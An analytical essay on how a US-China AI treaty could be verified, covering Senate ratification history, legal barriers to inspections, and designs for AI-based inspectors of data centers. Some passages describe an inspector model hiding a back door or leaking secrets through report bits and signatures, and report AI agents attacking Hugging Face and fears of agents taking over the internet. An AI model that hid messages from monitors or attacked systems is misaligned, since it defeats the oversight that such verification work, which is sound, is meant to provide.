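The Senate struck out all five and approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, according to Clinton's (1997) *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written the next day. On the day of the vote, Clinton had promised the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other members used it to spread chemical weapons technology, and Lott voted in favor.

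Congress passed the implementing law 18 months later, and it goes further than the conditions. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president may refuse any request to inspect a facility in the United States after deciding that the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty gives no member this right. Even under managed access, the host must admit inspectors, so a president who used this power to refuse a challenge inspection would break the treaty, even though American law allows the refusal. The president may also object to an individual inspector as a risk to national security or "economic well-being", and no court can review the objection (U.S. Code).

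No one has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to use the power to refuse one. But any other member could pass the same law. If an AI treaty between two countries contained this exception, Beijing would surely claim it too, and each government could then keep inspectors out of any data center it chose.

### The test ban in 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions. Kimball (1999), in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, notes that the treaty allows short-notice on-site inspections, which American negotiators had sought from Khrushchev. Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1997, and Republican leaders took no action on it for two years. In late September 1999, they offered a vote with less than two weeks' notice, and the Democrats, who had been demanding a vote, accepted.

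The administration soon saw that it would lose. Leaders of both parties tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, but the effort collapsed on October 13, the day of the vote, according to USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). The Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it, leaving it 19 votes short of approval. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes this as the first defeat of a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles.

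Clinton's whole national security team and four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty, as Vice President Al Gore pointed out after the Senate rejected it (International Information Programs' *Gore Statement on US Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty* (1999)). Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests. Most of them still supported the existing American moratorium on testing, according to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). The United States therefore continued to refrain from testing, but without the treaty's right to ask for inspections in Russia or China.

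Preparation explains some of the difference between the two votes. Biden and Helms had spent many hours negotiating conditions for the chemical treaty, and the chemical industry wanted it. The United States was also giving up very little, because it was already destroying its chemical weapons, whereas the test ban would have ruled out nuclear tests that many officials thought they might need again. An AI treaty would be more like the test ban in this respect, and it would also bring inspectors into private companies. The Senate has also become more partisan. When it last approved a major arms control treaty, New START in 2010, the vote was 71 to 26.

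### Searching an American data center

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would still apply after ratification, because no treaty can override the Constitution. The Supreme Court lets officials inspect some closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, without a warrant, but it has kept that list short. Inspections under an AI treaty would therefore probably need warrants like those in the chemical law. Under that law, officials first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, they ask a judge for a warrant, and the judge normally decides without hearing from the owner. Once the judge issues a warrant, willfully obstructing the inspection is illegal.

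A warrant for a routine inspection is fairly easy to get. The government has to show, among other things, that the treaty covers the site and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. The warrant must also state the latest date on which the inspection can end, and the law allows only one routine inspection a year at most plants. These limits suit inspectors who visit for a few days, but an AI inspector might run continuously for years, and a judge would have to decide whether that was one search or thousands. Congress could instead make consent to inspection a condition of a license to run a large data center. In the chemical law, however, it forbade officials to require anyone to give up a constitutional right in return for a federal contract or benefit.

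Searching an undeclared site would be much harder. Suppose Beijing suspected a warehouse in Texas and wanted inspectors there within 24 hours. American officials would have to show a judge evidence of a probable violation, and most of it would have to come from China, which might not want to reveal an informant or an intercepted message. The Justice Department would then have to argue, on a rival's behalf, for a search of an American company. If the judge found the evidence too weak and refused the search, the United States would be in breach of the treaty even if the warehouse contained nothing prohibited.

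#### Paying for stolen secrets

The Supreme Court decided in 1984 that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses one. The U.S. law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention applies this principle to foreign inspectors. A company that believes an inspector took or divulged its secrets must give a year's notice before it can sue the United States. During that year, American diplomats try to obtain redress. If the company then sues and presents a plausible case, the government has to disprove it.

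The court must consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere "a reasonable time after the inspection". That may be decent evidence of a leak in the chemical industry, but AI researchers often find similar methods independently within months. The government would struggle to prove that a Chinese company had invented something for itself, so taxpayers might end up compensating AI companies for their competitors' independent discoveries. The sums would be large. In the earlier illustration, a leak saved a rival about $1.2 billion on a single training run.

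The law also requires the United States to impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose leak made it liable, and for at least five years on a government that knowingly helped. The president can waive the sanctions on governments, and some of those would have little effect on China, which already can't buy American weapons.

#### Classified information

To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know it. Foreign citizens normally can't get a clearance, and a treaty inspector from China wouldn't get one.

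An AI inspector wouldn't need a security clearance, but American agencies generally treat a computer that processes classified information as classified too, and an official has to review whatever leaves it. If the inspector had read any secret military code, an American security officer would see its report before Beijing did and could withhold it. This review would protect American secrets, but it would also give Chinese officials a good reason not to believe the report. Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that the report would say only "compliant" or "not compliant", so that the officer could check only that it contained nothing else.

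#### Export rules

If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen, even in the United States, the Commerce Department's export rules treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. "Visual or other inspection" is enough if it reveals the technology. An engineer who let a Chinese inspector read controlled code without a license could therefore be committing a crime.

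Much ordinary training code may need no export license, but companies can't be sure that this will last. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled. The wording was too vague for Dodge and Hochberg to tell whether it covered the models, their use, or both. Anthropic withdrew the models from public release, although newer ones in the same series are now available. Military technology is subject to stricter rules, which generally prohibit exports to China.

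An AI inspector has an advantage here over a human one, because a program running in Virginia isn't a foreign citizen and its report of "compliant" is unlikely to reveal any technology. But Chinese engineers would have to help build and test the inspector, which might require them to see American chips and software. Officials can solve this more easily than the warrant problem, because they can issue a license or write an exemption. The same rules already exempt certain exports to the IAEA and the OPCW.

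### What Chinese law requires

China's constitution gives the decision to ratify important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 legislators that usually meets every two months. The 1990 law on treaty procedure requires this step for political treaties and any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law, among others, so an agreement on foreign inspectors would need it on at least two grounds. The State Council, China's cabinet, reviews the treaty first. The Standing Committee then decides by a majority of all its members, and the president ratifies the treaty accordingly.

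The Standing Committee doesn't defy the Communist Party's leaders, so the leaders need not fear losing a vote as Clinton did, but they can still use the committee to delay ratification. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the same day as the United States, and its government had sent the treaty to the legislature by 2000. The legislature has neither approved nor rejected it, which has spared China both the limits ratification would impose and the embarrassment of a public defeat.

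An inspector in a Chinese data center would also have to deal with several security laws:

- The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in defense, diplomacy, the economy, and science and technology. Officials may share them with foreigners only under state procedures and with a confidentiality agreement.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. Companies that want to send "important data" abroad face separate controls, and there are stricter rules for "core" data that concern national security.
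- The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers more than state secrets. Stealing, buying or illegally providing other documents and data that concern national security and interests can also be espionage if a foreign organization is behind it.
- The Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese citizen or company gives controlled technology to a foreigner, much like the American rule on deemed exports.

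Read literally, these laws could make most of an inspector's work a crime, but nearly all of their prohibitions depend on whether officials have given permission. The Data Security Law requires officials to handle foreign requests in line with China's treaties. The Standing Committee can also amend most of these laws itself, in the same session in which it ratifies a treaty. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of OPCW inspections, so its secrecy laws evidently don't rule out foreign inspectors when the leadership wants them.

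The vagueness of the laws could still weaken inspections. An engineer in Hangzhou would be much safer saying nothing than answering an inspector's question and trusting the security services to treat the answer as authorized, both now and after the next change in relations with Washington. An American inspector who met this silence couldn't expect a Chinese court to help, whereas a Chinese inspector in Texas could at least read the judge's order. Dodge and Hochberg are right that the two legal systems would give inspectors unequal help, though they exaggerate when they treat Chinese cheating as certain.

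### When both leaders agree and the deal still fails

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if it is, an agreement would need approval within each country. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with each other and with the people at home whose approval the deal needs. Putnam called the set of deals those people would approve the country's win-set. A deal can succeed only if it lies in both countries' win-sets.

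Suppose negotiators rate access to data centers from 0 (satellites only) to 10 (all code and weights), and both countries must accept the same level.

| | Least access wanted in the other country | Most access tolerated at home |
|---|---|---|
| American president | 4 | 8 |
| Chinese leader | 3 | 6 |
| Senator who would cast the 67th vote | 7 | 5 |

The two leaders can agree on any level of access from 4 to 6, so they sign a treaty at 5. The senator votes against it because 5 is too little access to Chinese data centers. If the president asks for 7, the Chinese leader refuses. Even if he agreed, the senator would still vote no, because 7 is too much access to American data centers. No equal level of access can win the senator's vote.

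Real critics have taken the senator's position. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* faulted Washington for dropping its demand for inspections at any time and place, which would have applied to American factories too. An earlier Heritage paper, Spring's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), made both complaints in its subtitle, "Unverifiable, Unenforceable, and A Burden To Business", and Helms made both in one speech.

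Both complaints can be true. Inspectors can learn trade secrets at an honest company's declared plant while a cheater makes poison gas in a shed they never hear about. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if inspectors read everything at a well-known American company but missed a hidden data center in western China. But a critic who makes both complaints may also simply want no treaty, and outsiders can't easily tell, because setting an impossible condition sounds more reasonable than refusing outright.

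The conditions of 1997 solved the problem by making access unequal in practice. American companies got the protection of warrants and American samples stayed in the country, while the treaty's text still required full access everywhere else. More than 160 governments had signed by then, and they accepted this because they wanted the United States to join. In an AI treaty, China would be the only other party, or by far the most important one, and could copy every American condition. In the example, if the Senate cut access to American data centers to 5, China would cut access to its own to 5, and the senator would be no more satisfied than before.

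Putnam also pointed out that a small win-set can help a negotiator. A president can tell Beijing that the Senate will accept nothing below 7, much as Kennedy pointed to Congress in 1963. A Chinese leader can't say this as convincingly about the Standing Committee, but may have to win over the army and the security services, as even Khrushchev had to win over his ministers. Both leaders may exaggerate so much that their win-sets no longer overlap. Putnam distinguished between leaders who break a deal on purpose and leaders who can't get it approved at home, but the other side may not see the difference. Chinese officials who had watched the Senate reject the test ban might well demand that it vote before any American inspector entered a Chinese data center.

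A president could try to change the senator's mind with conditions, promises and pressure from industry, as Clinton did in 1997. Better technology could also help. The senator wants level 7 because weaker inspections would miss too much cheating. If a new inspector could catch as much at level 5 as earlier ones had at level 7, the senator could vote for the treaty the two leaders had already signed.

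## Can an inspector be built that checks compliance and keeps secrets?

Engineers have been trying since the 1990s to build inspection devices that can find violations without revealing anything else, first for nuclear warheads and more recently for data centers.

### Information barriers for warheads

Suppose Russia agrees to dismantle a warhead and presents a closed container. An inspector wants to confirm that it holds weapons plutonium, but the measurements that would prove this could also reveal how the weapon is built. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements, hides them, and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

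The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Plutonium emits gamma rays at particular energies, from which a detector can measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons material. If the ratio was below 0.1 and there was enough plutonium, the device showed a green light. The detailed readings stayed inside the device. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated a version of the device to Russian visitors at Los Alamos, using a real weapon component.

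Both sides have reason to distrust the device. The inspector sees only a light, which the host could have wired to turn green every time. The host worries that the device is storing the readings or sending them out. If the inspector brings the device, the host won't let it leave after it has measured a warhead, and if the host builds it, the inspector has little reason to trust it. One remedy is to make several copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which one to take home and dismantle. This works well for simple devices, but Harack and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to map the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical.

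In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier for warhead inspections around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, few enough to examine, whereas an H100 AI chip has 80 billion. The 6502's designers are also very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

The Trilateral Initiative ended without any inspections, partly for political reasons, and no treaty has used an information barrier on warheads since. An inspector in a data center would need far more complex electronics than a warhead barrier and would often have to answer a vaguer question, because no ratio shows whether a training method breaks the rules.

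### Network taps and recomputation

Most inspection designs for data centers rely on cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short string, typically 256 bits, calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The host can therefore hand over the fingerprint of a secret file today and open the file in a sealed room next month, and the inspecting state will know that it is the same file.

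In the basic design, network taps on the cables between groups of chips calculate fingerprints of the traffic and send only those to the inspecting state. The host keeps the traffic and a rough description of each job. Later the inspecting state picks some moments at random, so the host can't know in advance which ones will be checked. The host gives the records for those moments to a sealed computer, which checks whether they match the fingerprints and then repeats the calculation to see whether it produces the recorded output.

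Checking random samples of a data center's work takes little computing power. If n samples all pass, the inspecting state can be 95 percent sure that violations make up less than about 3/n of the work. A data center with 100,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, so a run at MIRI's upper threshold would use about 0.03 percent of its annual capacity. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a run of that size, the inspecting state would need about 9,500 samples a year, or 26 a day. If each sample covered one minute of work by a group of 128 chips, one such group could recompute a year's samples in about a week. All of this assumes that the inspector can recognize a piece of a forbidden run.

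Training is much harder to record than inference. If the whole data center were used for training the way Llama 3.1 was trained, its groups would exchange nearly nine exabytes a day in each direction, enough to fill about 300,000 large disk drives. No host could store that much, so the host would have to record traffic only at randomly chosen moments, or save the model at intervals and recompute the traffic in between.

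Rounding also complicates recomputation. Chips round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and large AI systems often vary the order. Harack and colleagues think exact repetition might be possible but difficult. The host could record the order, or the two governments could tolerate small differences, though any tolerance would leave some room for cheating. If one in a thousand samples from an honest host failed to match, checking 9,500 samples a year would produce nine or ten false alarms. Each could start a diplomatic crisis unless the governments had agreed on how to investigate it.

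### A jointly checked data center

Harack and colleagues propose doing the checking in a second, smaller data center in a neutral country. The host's data center would produce the fingerprints using either confidential computing or new network hardware that the two governments had examined together. Confidential computing is a feature of recent AI chips that hides data even from the machine's owner and lets the chip sign a statement of what code it is running. Harack and colleagues think simple network hardware of this kind might take only months to build if governments made a serious effort, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take years to reach most data centers.

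The host would then send encrypted records to the neutral data center, which both governments would have inspected and would keep watching. Computers there would confirm that the records matched the fingerprints, run the inspecting state's tests, and give both governments the results. They would then delete the records without anyone having read them.

The inspecting state could keep its test questions secret so that the host couldn't train a model to pass them. But a secret test could probe a military model for weaknesses. The host may therefore examine the program that runs the test and refuse it, though frequent refusals would make it look guilty. Harack and colleagues suggest that neutral countries could examine the tests, or that several governments could build rival versions and compare the results. They offer these ideas as starting points and don't think they have solved the problem.

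Both governments have to trust the building and everything in it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order", and Harack and colleagues concede that nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a facility well enough. A defense ministry that won't let foreigners into a data center at home is also unlikely to send that center's files abroad, even though the plan would let it wipe the machines there at any time.

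For military computing, Harack and colleagues propose putting a small data center inside a shipping container, which engineers from both sides would check and seal. The host could then move it anywhere. The container would keep sending proof that nobody had opened it and that its chips were following the rules, without revealing its location. A government could then put military chips under a treaty without showing an adversary where to strike, but it would have to bring the container back for reinspection whenever it wanted to replace a broken chip. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

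### Designs that need no shared chip

The United States and China may never find a complex chip they both trust. Some engineers have therefore drafted designs in which each government trusts only its own computers, and the few shared parts are too simple to hide much. The most important shared part is an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two and contains no electronics.

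A splitter on the host's cable sends a copy of the traffic to the inspecting state's fingerprinting device, which sits inside the host's building. A second splitter copies the device's output, so the host can calculate the fingerprints itself and confirm that they match before forwarding them.

This check is essential because fingerprints look like random numbers. If the device sent one fingerprint a second for each of the roughly 780 groups in a 100,000-chip data center, it would send about two gigabytes a day. Nobody could tell by looking whether those were fingerprints or pieces of a stolen model, and at that rate the device could send out a compressed trillion-weight model in less than eight months. If every fingerprint has to match the host's own calculation, the device can't use them to send anything else.

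The sampled records go to a sealed room in the same building, where each government has its own computer. Both computers repeat the work, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. If they disagree, a third country's computer could break the tie, or people could come to investigate.

| Design | What the host hands over | What the inspecting state learns | What both sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
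| Network taps and recomputation | Fingerprints and job descriptions; records of sampled work, to a sealed computer | Whether the samples match and follow the rules | The taps and the sealed computer |
| Jointly checked data center | Fingerprints; encrypted records, to a neutral country | Test results | The neutral data center, and the chips or network hardware that produce the fingerprints |
| No shared chip | Fingerprints and job descriptions; records of sampled work, to both governments' computers in a sealed room | Whether the samples match and follow the rules | Simple optical parts and the seals on the room |

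In theory, the design without a shared chip answers the objections best, because no secret records leave the host's building and neither side has to trust the other's electronics, but it is also the least developed. The host has to let a rival's computer read its most sensitive files. The inspecting state has to leave that computer for years in a building its rival controls, and rely on cameras, seals and perhaps guards to protect it.

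### How an AI inspector would work

Ordinary software can count operations or compare two outputs. Judging whether a piece of code uses a forbidden training method takes something closer to an expert's understanding, so an AI inspector would be most useful there. It could work as follows:

1. The two governments agree on a model, its instructions, the questions it has to answer, and the answers it may give.
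2. Each government tests the model on its own computers for as long as it likes. Both then record fingerprints of the weights and the instructions.
3. Technicians from both sides load the files onto computers in a sealed room on the host's site and check the fingerprints.
4. The host supplies code, job logs and other records, and the computers compare these with fingerprints that network taps took when the work was done.
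5. The inspector reads the records and picks an answer from the agreed list, such as "compliant", "not compliant" or "unclear".
6. A second copy of the inspector, on the host's own hardware, has to give the same answer. The host then forwards it at a fixed hour, so that the timing carries no message.
7. Technicians erase the computers' memory. The host keeps the original records under seal in case there is a dispute.

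Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that software has a great advantage over human inspectors because both sides can examine every byte of its code and design it to forget what it has read. This is true of ordinary programs. An AI model can also forget more reliably than a person, but nobody can check it as thoroughly as Harack's argument requires, because reading its weights can't rule out a back door.

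Letting the host examine the inspector also creates a risk, because the host could practice on its copy until it knew what the inspector tended to miss. The inspecting state would want to hold back some of its questions until the day of the inspection, but the host would want to see them first. The governments could compromise by letting a neutral country read the questions in advance.

If the answer was "unclear", people might have to inspect the records themselves. Harack and colleagues describe human assessors who would enter the sealed facility, examine the records, and send out one bit for each judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that distant observers could see. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might afterwards be barred from working for AI companies for several years or, in an extreme case, have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider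 isolation unworkable in most situations.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a prototype that resembles an AI inspector. A language model acting as auditor reads a private codebase and answers questions about it, such as whether it implements the algorithm described in a paper. The person asking never sees the code. In tests, the auditor correctly distinguished code that did what it should from code that didn't. This is encouraging, but faulty code is easier to detect than code a government has disguised. The most capable models also ran outside the protected hardware, though newer chips should eventually fix this, according to the paper.

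### How much could a report leak?

Suppose the inspector may send 1,000 bits a day, enough for 125 characters of text, and a hidden instruction makes it use every bit to leak secrets. Sending the trillion-weight model from the earlier example would take 44 million years, or 11 million if compressed. But a page about a training method has only about 3,000 characters, which an ordinary compression program might reduce to 14,000 bits. The inspector could send that in two weeks.

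The table compares this with shorter reports. The hint in the second column is the earlier 300-character description of a training method.

| What the inspector may send | Hint (600 bits) | Page (14,000 bits) | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits a day | Less than a day | 2 weeks | 11 million years |
| One of three answers a day | About a year | 24 years | 7 billion years |
| One of three answers a month | 32 years | 740 years | 210 billion years |

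A 1,000-bit limit therefore protects the weights but does little to protect the methods. Limiting the inspector to one of three answers each month protects both, because any method would be long out of date before the inspector finished describing it. In practice, leaks would be even slower, because to encode a secret the inspector would have to answer "not compliant" or "unclear" when neither was true, and an honest host would demand an investigation the first time that happened.

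The inspecting state may also want to confirm that the report is genuine, which requires a digital signature of a few hundred bits. Those bits look random, so secrets could be hidden in them. To prevent this, the host should insist on a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

Some bits are more valuable than others, however. A truthful "yes" to "Does this company use method X?" is one bit, but it could save a rival months of experiments. Harack and colleagues warn that a series of such questions about a company's training code could reveal much of it. The governments therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the length of the answers.

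If the inspector reports only "not compliant," the inspecting state doesn't learn which rule the host broke or where, and its president has no details to show allies or the Senate. The treaty could provide for short reports in ordinary months and fuller ones after a suspected violation, when the host's claim to secrecy is weaker. But a host that feared false alarms would resist this, because each one would expose secrets.

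### What nobody can prove yet

Hidden behavior in the model is the hardest problem. The second copy in step 6 would catch tampering with the computers but not a back door in the model itself, because both copies would behave the same way.

The governments could use two different models, one built by each side. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheater has a 20 percent chance of getting past one check and a 5 percent chance of getting past another, so the chance of getting past both is 1 percent if the checks are independent. But two language models that learned from much the same text will probably share some blind spots, so the real figure would be higher. The governments would also have to decide what happens when the models disagree. The system would catch the most cheating if it reported a violation whenever either model found one, but to prevent leaks it should report only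 what both models agree on. If each model wrongly accused an honest host in 2 percent of inspections, reporting every accusation could nearly double the false alarms, to just under 4 percent.

The inspecting state also needs proof that the right model ran. With confidential computing, the chip signs a statement that identifies the software, so the proof is reliable only if the chip is. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia didn't design the H100's protection to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and the chip would be in a building that the host controls. China would also have to trust an American manufacturer.

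A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is a mathematical demonstration that a calculation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs or trusting the computer that produced it. But these proofs are slow to produce. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed about 13 minutes on an AI chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, far smaller than today's best models. Harack and colleagues consider the method impractical on a large scale, although random sampling reduces the number of proofs an inspector would need.

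Erasure is hard to prove because a computer can display "deleted" and keep the file. One approach is to fill all of the machine's memory and drives with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine answers correctly and quickly, it has no room left for the old data. A typical server with eight H100s has about 2.6 terabytes of working memory, which a fast connection could fill in under a minute. Its drives hold another 30 terabytes, which would take about ten minutes more. This works only if both sides know exactly how much storage the machine has and are sure it can't fetch the answers from somewhere else.

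The host can often do without such proof, because it can refuse to let the machines leave. An eight-chip server cost about $250,000 in 2025, and the host could even shred one after each inspection. The inspecting state needs the proof more, since its secret test questions stay behind in its rival's building. If the host shreds the machine, the inspecting state also loses the chance to examine it and check whether it ran as intended. Warhead inspectors had the same problem with equipment that the host wouldn't let them take home.

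### What engineers have tested

The first practical trial took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. They wanted to find out whether two organizations could test a model together while Anthropic kept its model secret and UK AISI kept its questions secret. The trial used only public material, with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, standing in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset standing in for UK AISI's questions.

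Each organization kept its file on its own servers and published a fake version in the same format. A researcher used the fakes to write the test program, and both organizations read and approved it. The real files were then encrypted and sent to an H100 on Microsoft's cloud with confidential computing switched on. The chip ran the approved program and sent the result to the researcher. The software then deleted what was left of the files, and the chip shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers ran for 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was friendly and on the same call.

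*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) concludes from this and an earlier project with the video site Dailymotion that privacy, security and trade secrets are no longer conclusive reasons for companies to turn away outside researchers. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved and that scaling up is an engineering problem. Trask and colleagues are more cautious, listing unsolved problems such as information leaking through the way chips in a large cluster communicate, and noting that the model's design was fully visible to the researcher. Beers and Toner's conclusion seems fair for academics and friendly regulators, but it doesn't apply to a rival government. Harack makes roughly this distinction, since he thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it to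 protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

A second trial used real secrets. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own prompts. Those prompts tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore, according to the technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026).

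The Singapore test is the closest anyone has come to a foreign-trusted inspection of a commercial model. A Singaporean government body tested Google's secret model without Google having to reveal the model, and Google didn't see the questions. But Singapore had to trust Nvidia's chips on Google's own cloud, which would be much harder for China. The test also measured only how the model answers questions, and a treaty inspector would need to know how Google trained it.

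Two other projects are closer to treaty inspection, but neither has announced results. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. To handle the rounding problem, it uses DiFR, a method for comparing a model's output with that of a reference copy when the two don't match exactly. It is working separately on memory wipes and power measurements. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a working research cluster and lets a red team look for weaknesses by trying to defeat the equipment.

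Lucid's project should produce the more useful evidence. A government pays for the red team, which controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures. None of the earlier trials faced a skilled attacker. Until one of these designs has survived such attacks for a year or two, a security service would have good grounds to advise against using any of them.

### Inspectors from countries without frontier labs

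People will still have to guard the sealed room, check the hardware and settle disputes. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia help provide these people. A country with frontier AI companies might go easy on them or use an inspection to steal their competitors' methods. Australia has no company that could benefit, and it has relevant experience. It helped rescue the nuclear test ban in 1996 by taking the deadlocked text to the UN General Assembly, and it hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring stations, the third most of any country. Its government already has one office for nuclear and chemical safeguards and another for AI safety, though neither has the job of verifying AI agreements.

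The Lowy Institute admits that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to see Australia as equally neutral, because it is an American ally. This is a serious weakness, since Australia shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes partnership, and Chinese officials would assume that anything an Australian inspector learned would soon reach Washington. Australia has no frontier AI company, which removes its commercial reason to spy, but it still has a military reason.

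Each side could instead choose some of the neutral countries. The 1953 Korean War armistice created such a commission to check that neither side was bringing in reinforcements. The American-led command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The four members often split two against two, and the American-led command ended the inspections in the South in 1956. A commission on AI could also deadlock if it had to judge whether a government was cheating.

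Countries such as Australia, Singapore or Switzerland would have an easier job if an AI inspector read the companies' code. Their staff could watch the seals, operate the computer that breaks ties, and check secret test questions without seeing the code themselves. These countries wouldn't need many people who can recognize a disguised training run. Those people mostly work for the companies under inspection, and Australia's AI safety institute has only A$29.9 million for four years.

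Australia could host trials of monitoring equipment well before a treaty exists. It has 160 data centers and another 90 in development, and the Lowy Institute suggests that the government support operators who volunteer to install the equipment and let researchers use it. Early research indicates that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other work, but nobody knows how well this works in large commercial data centers. Chinese and American engineers could both attend the trials without either government having to give outsiders access to a data center in its own country.

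## Where do Washington and Beijing stand, and what could move them?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither government had publicly asked to inspect the other's data centers. Both had also dismissed the idea of slowing AI development, and an agreement to do that is the kind an inspector would check.

### The call for a slower pace

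*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of frontier AI companies, has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked Washington to support international work on tools for slowing down together. The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it doesn't mention China or inspectors.

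In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown, though not a halt. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. The last step of his plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, would mean "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In November, he described this step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety while keeping export controls in place.

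The heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slower pace, according to Goldstein and Salib (2026) in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Within days, Leicht and Singer (2026) reported in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Trump had indicated he wasn't interested and that China's Foreign Ministry had called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Both governments were refusing a slowdown, not inspectors.

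### What the September summit produced

Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. He and the U.S. president had agreed months earlier to start a government dialogue on AI, according to People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026). At the summit, the two sides named the dialogue, set a date for it, and added a channel for reporting AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official wording. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November", and the Chinese text an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is harmless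 in a press release, but both governments would need exactly the same definition of a training run in an inspection treaty.

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the Trump-Xi summit had brought "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The quoted passages don't mention inspection, verification or limits on training.

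The incident channel depends on each government to report its own failures. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent, Beijing might choose not to tell Washington. Existing channels have also failed when needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel could still build some trust over time, because each government could check the warnings it received against its own intelligence.

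### What has happened since

In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). On November 10, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is closer to verification than anything else either government has proposed. Two governments building an AI inspector together would first have to agree on how to test it, but they can exchange testing methods without letting anyone into a data center.

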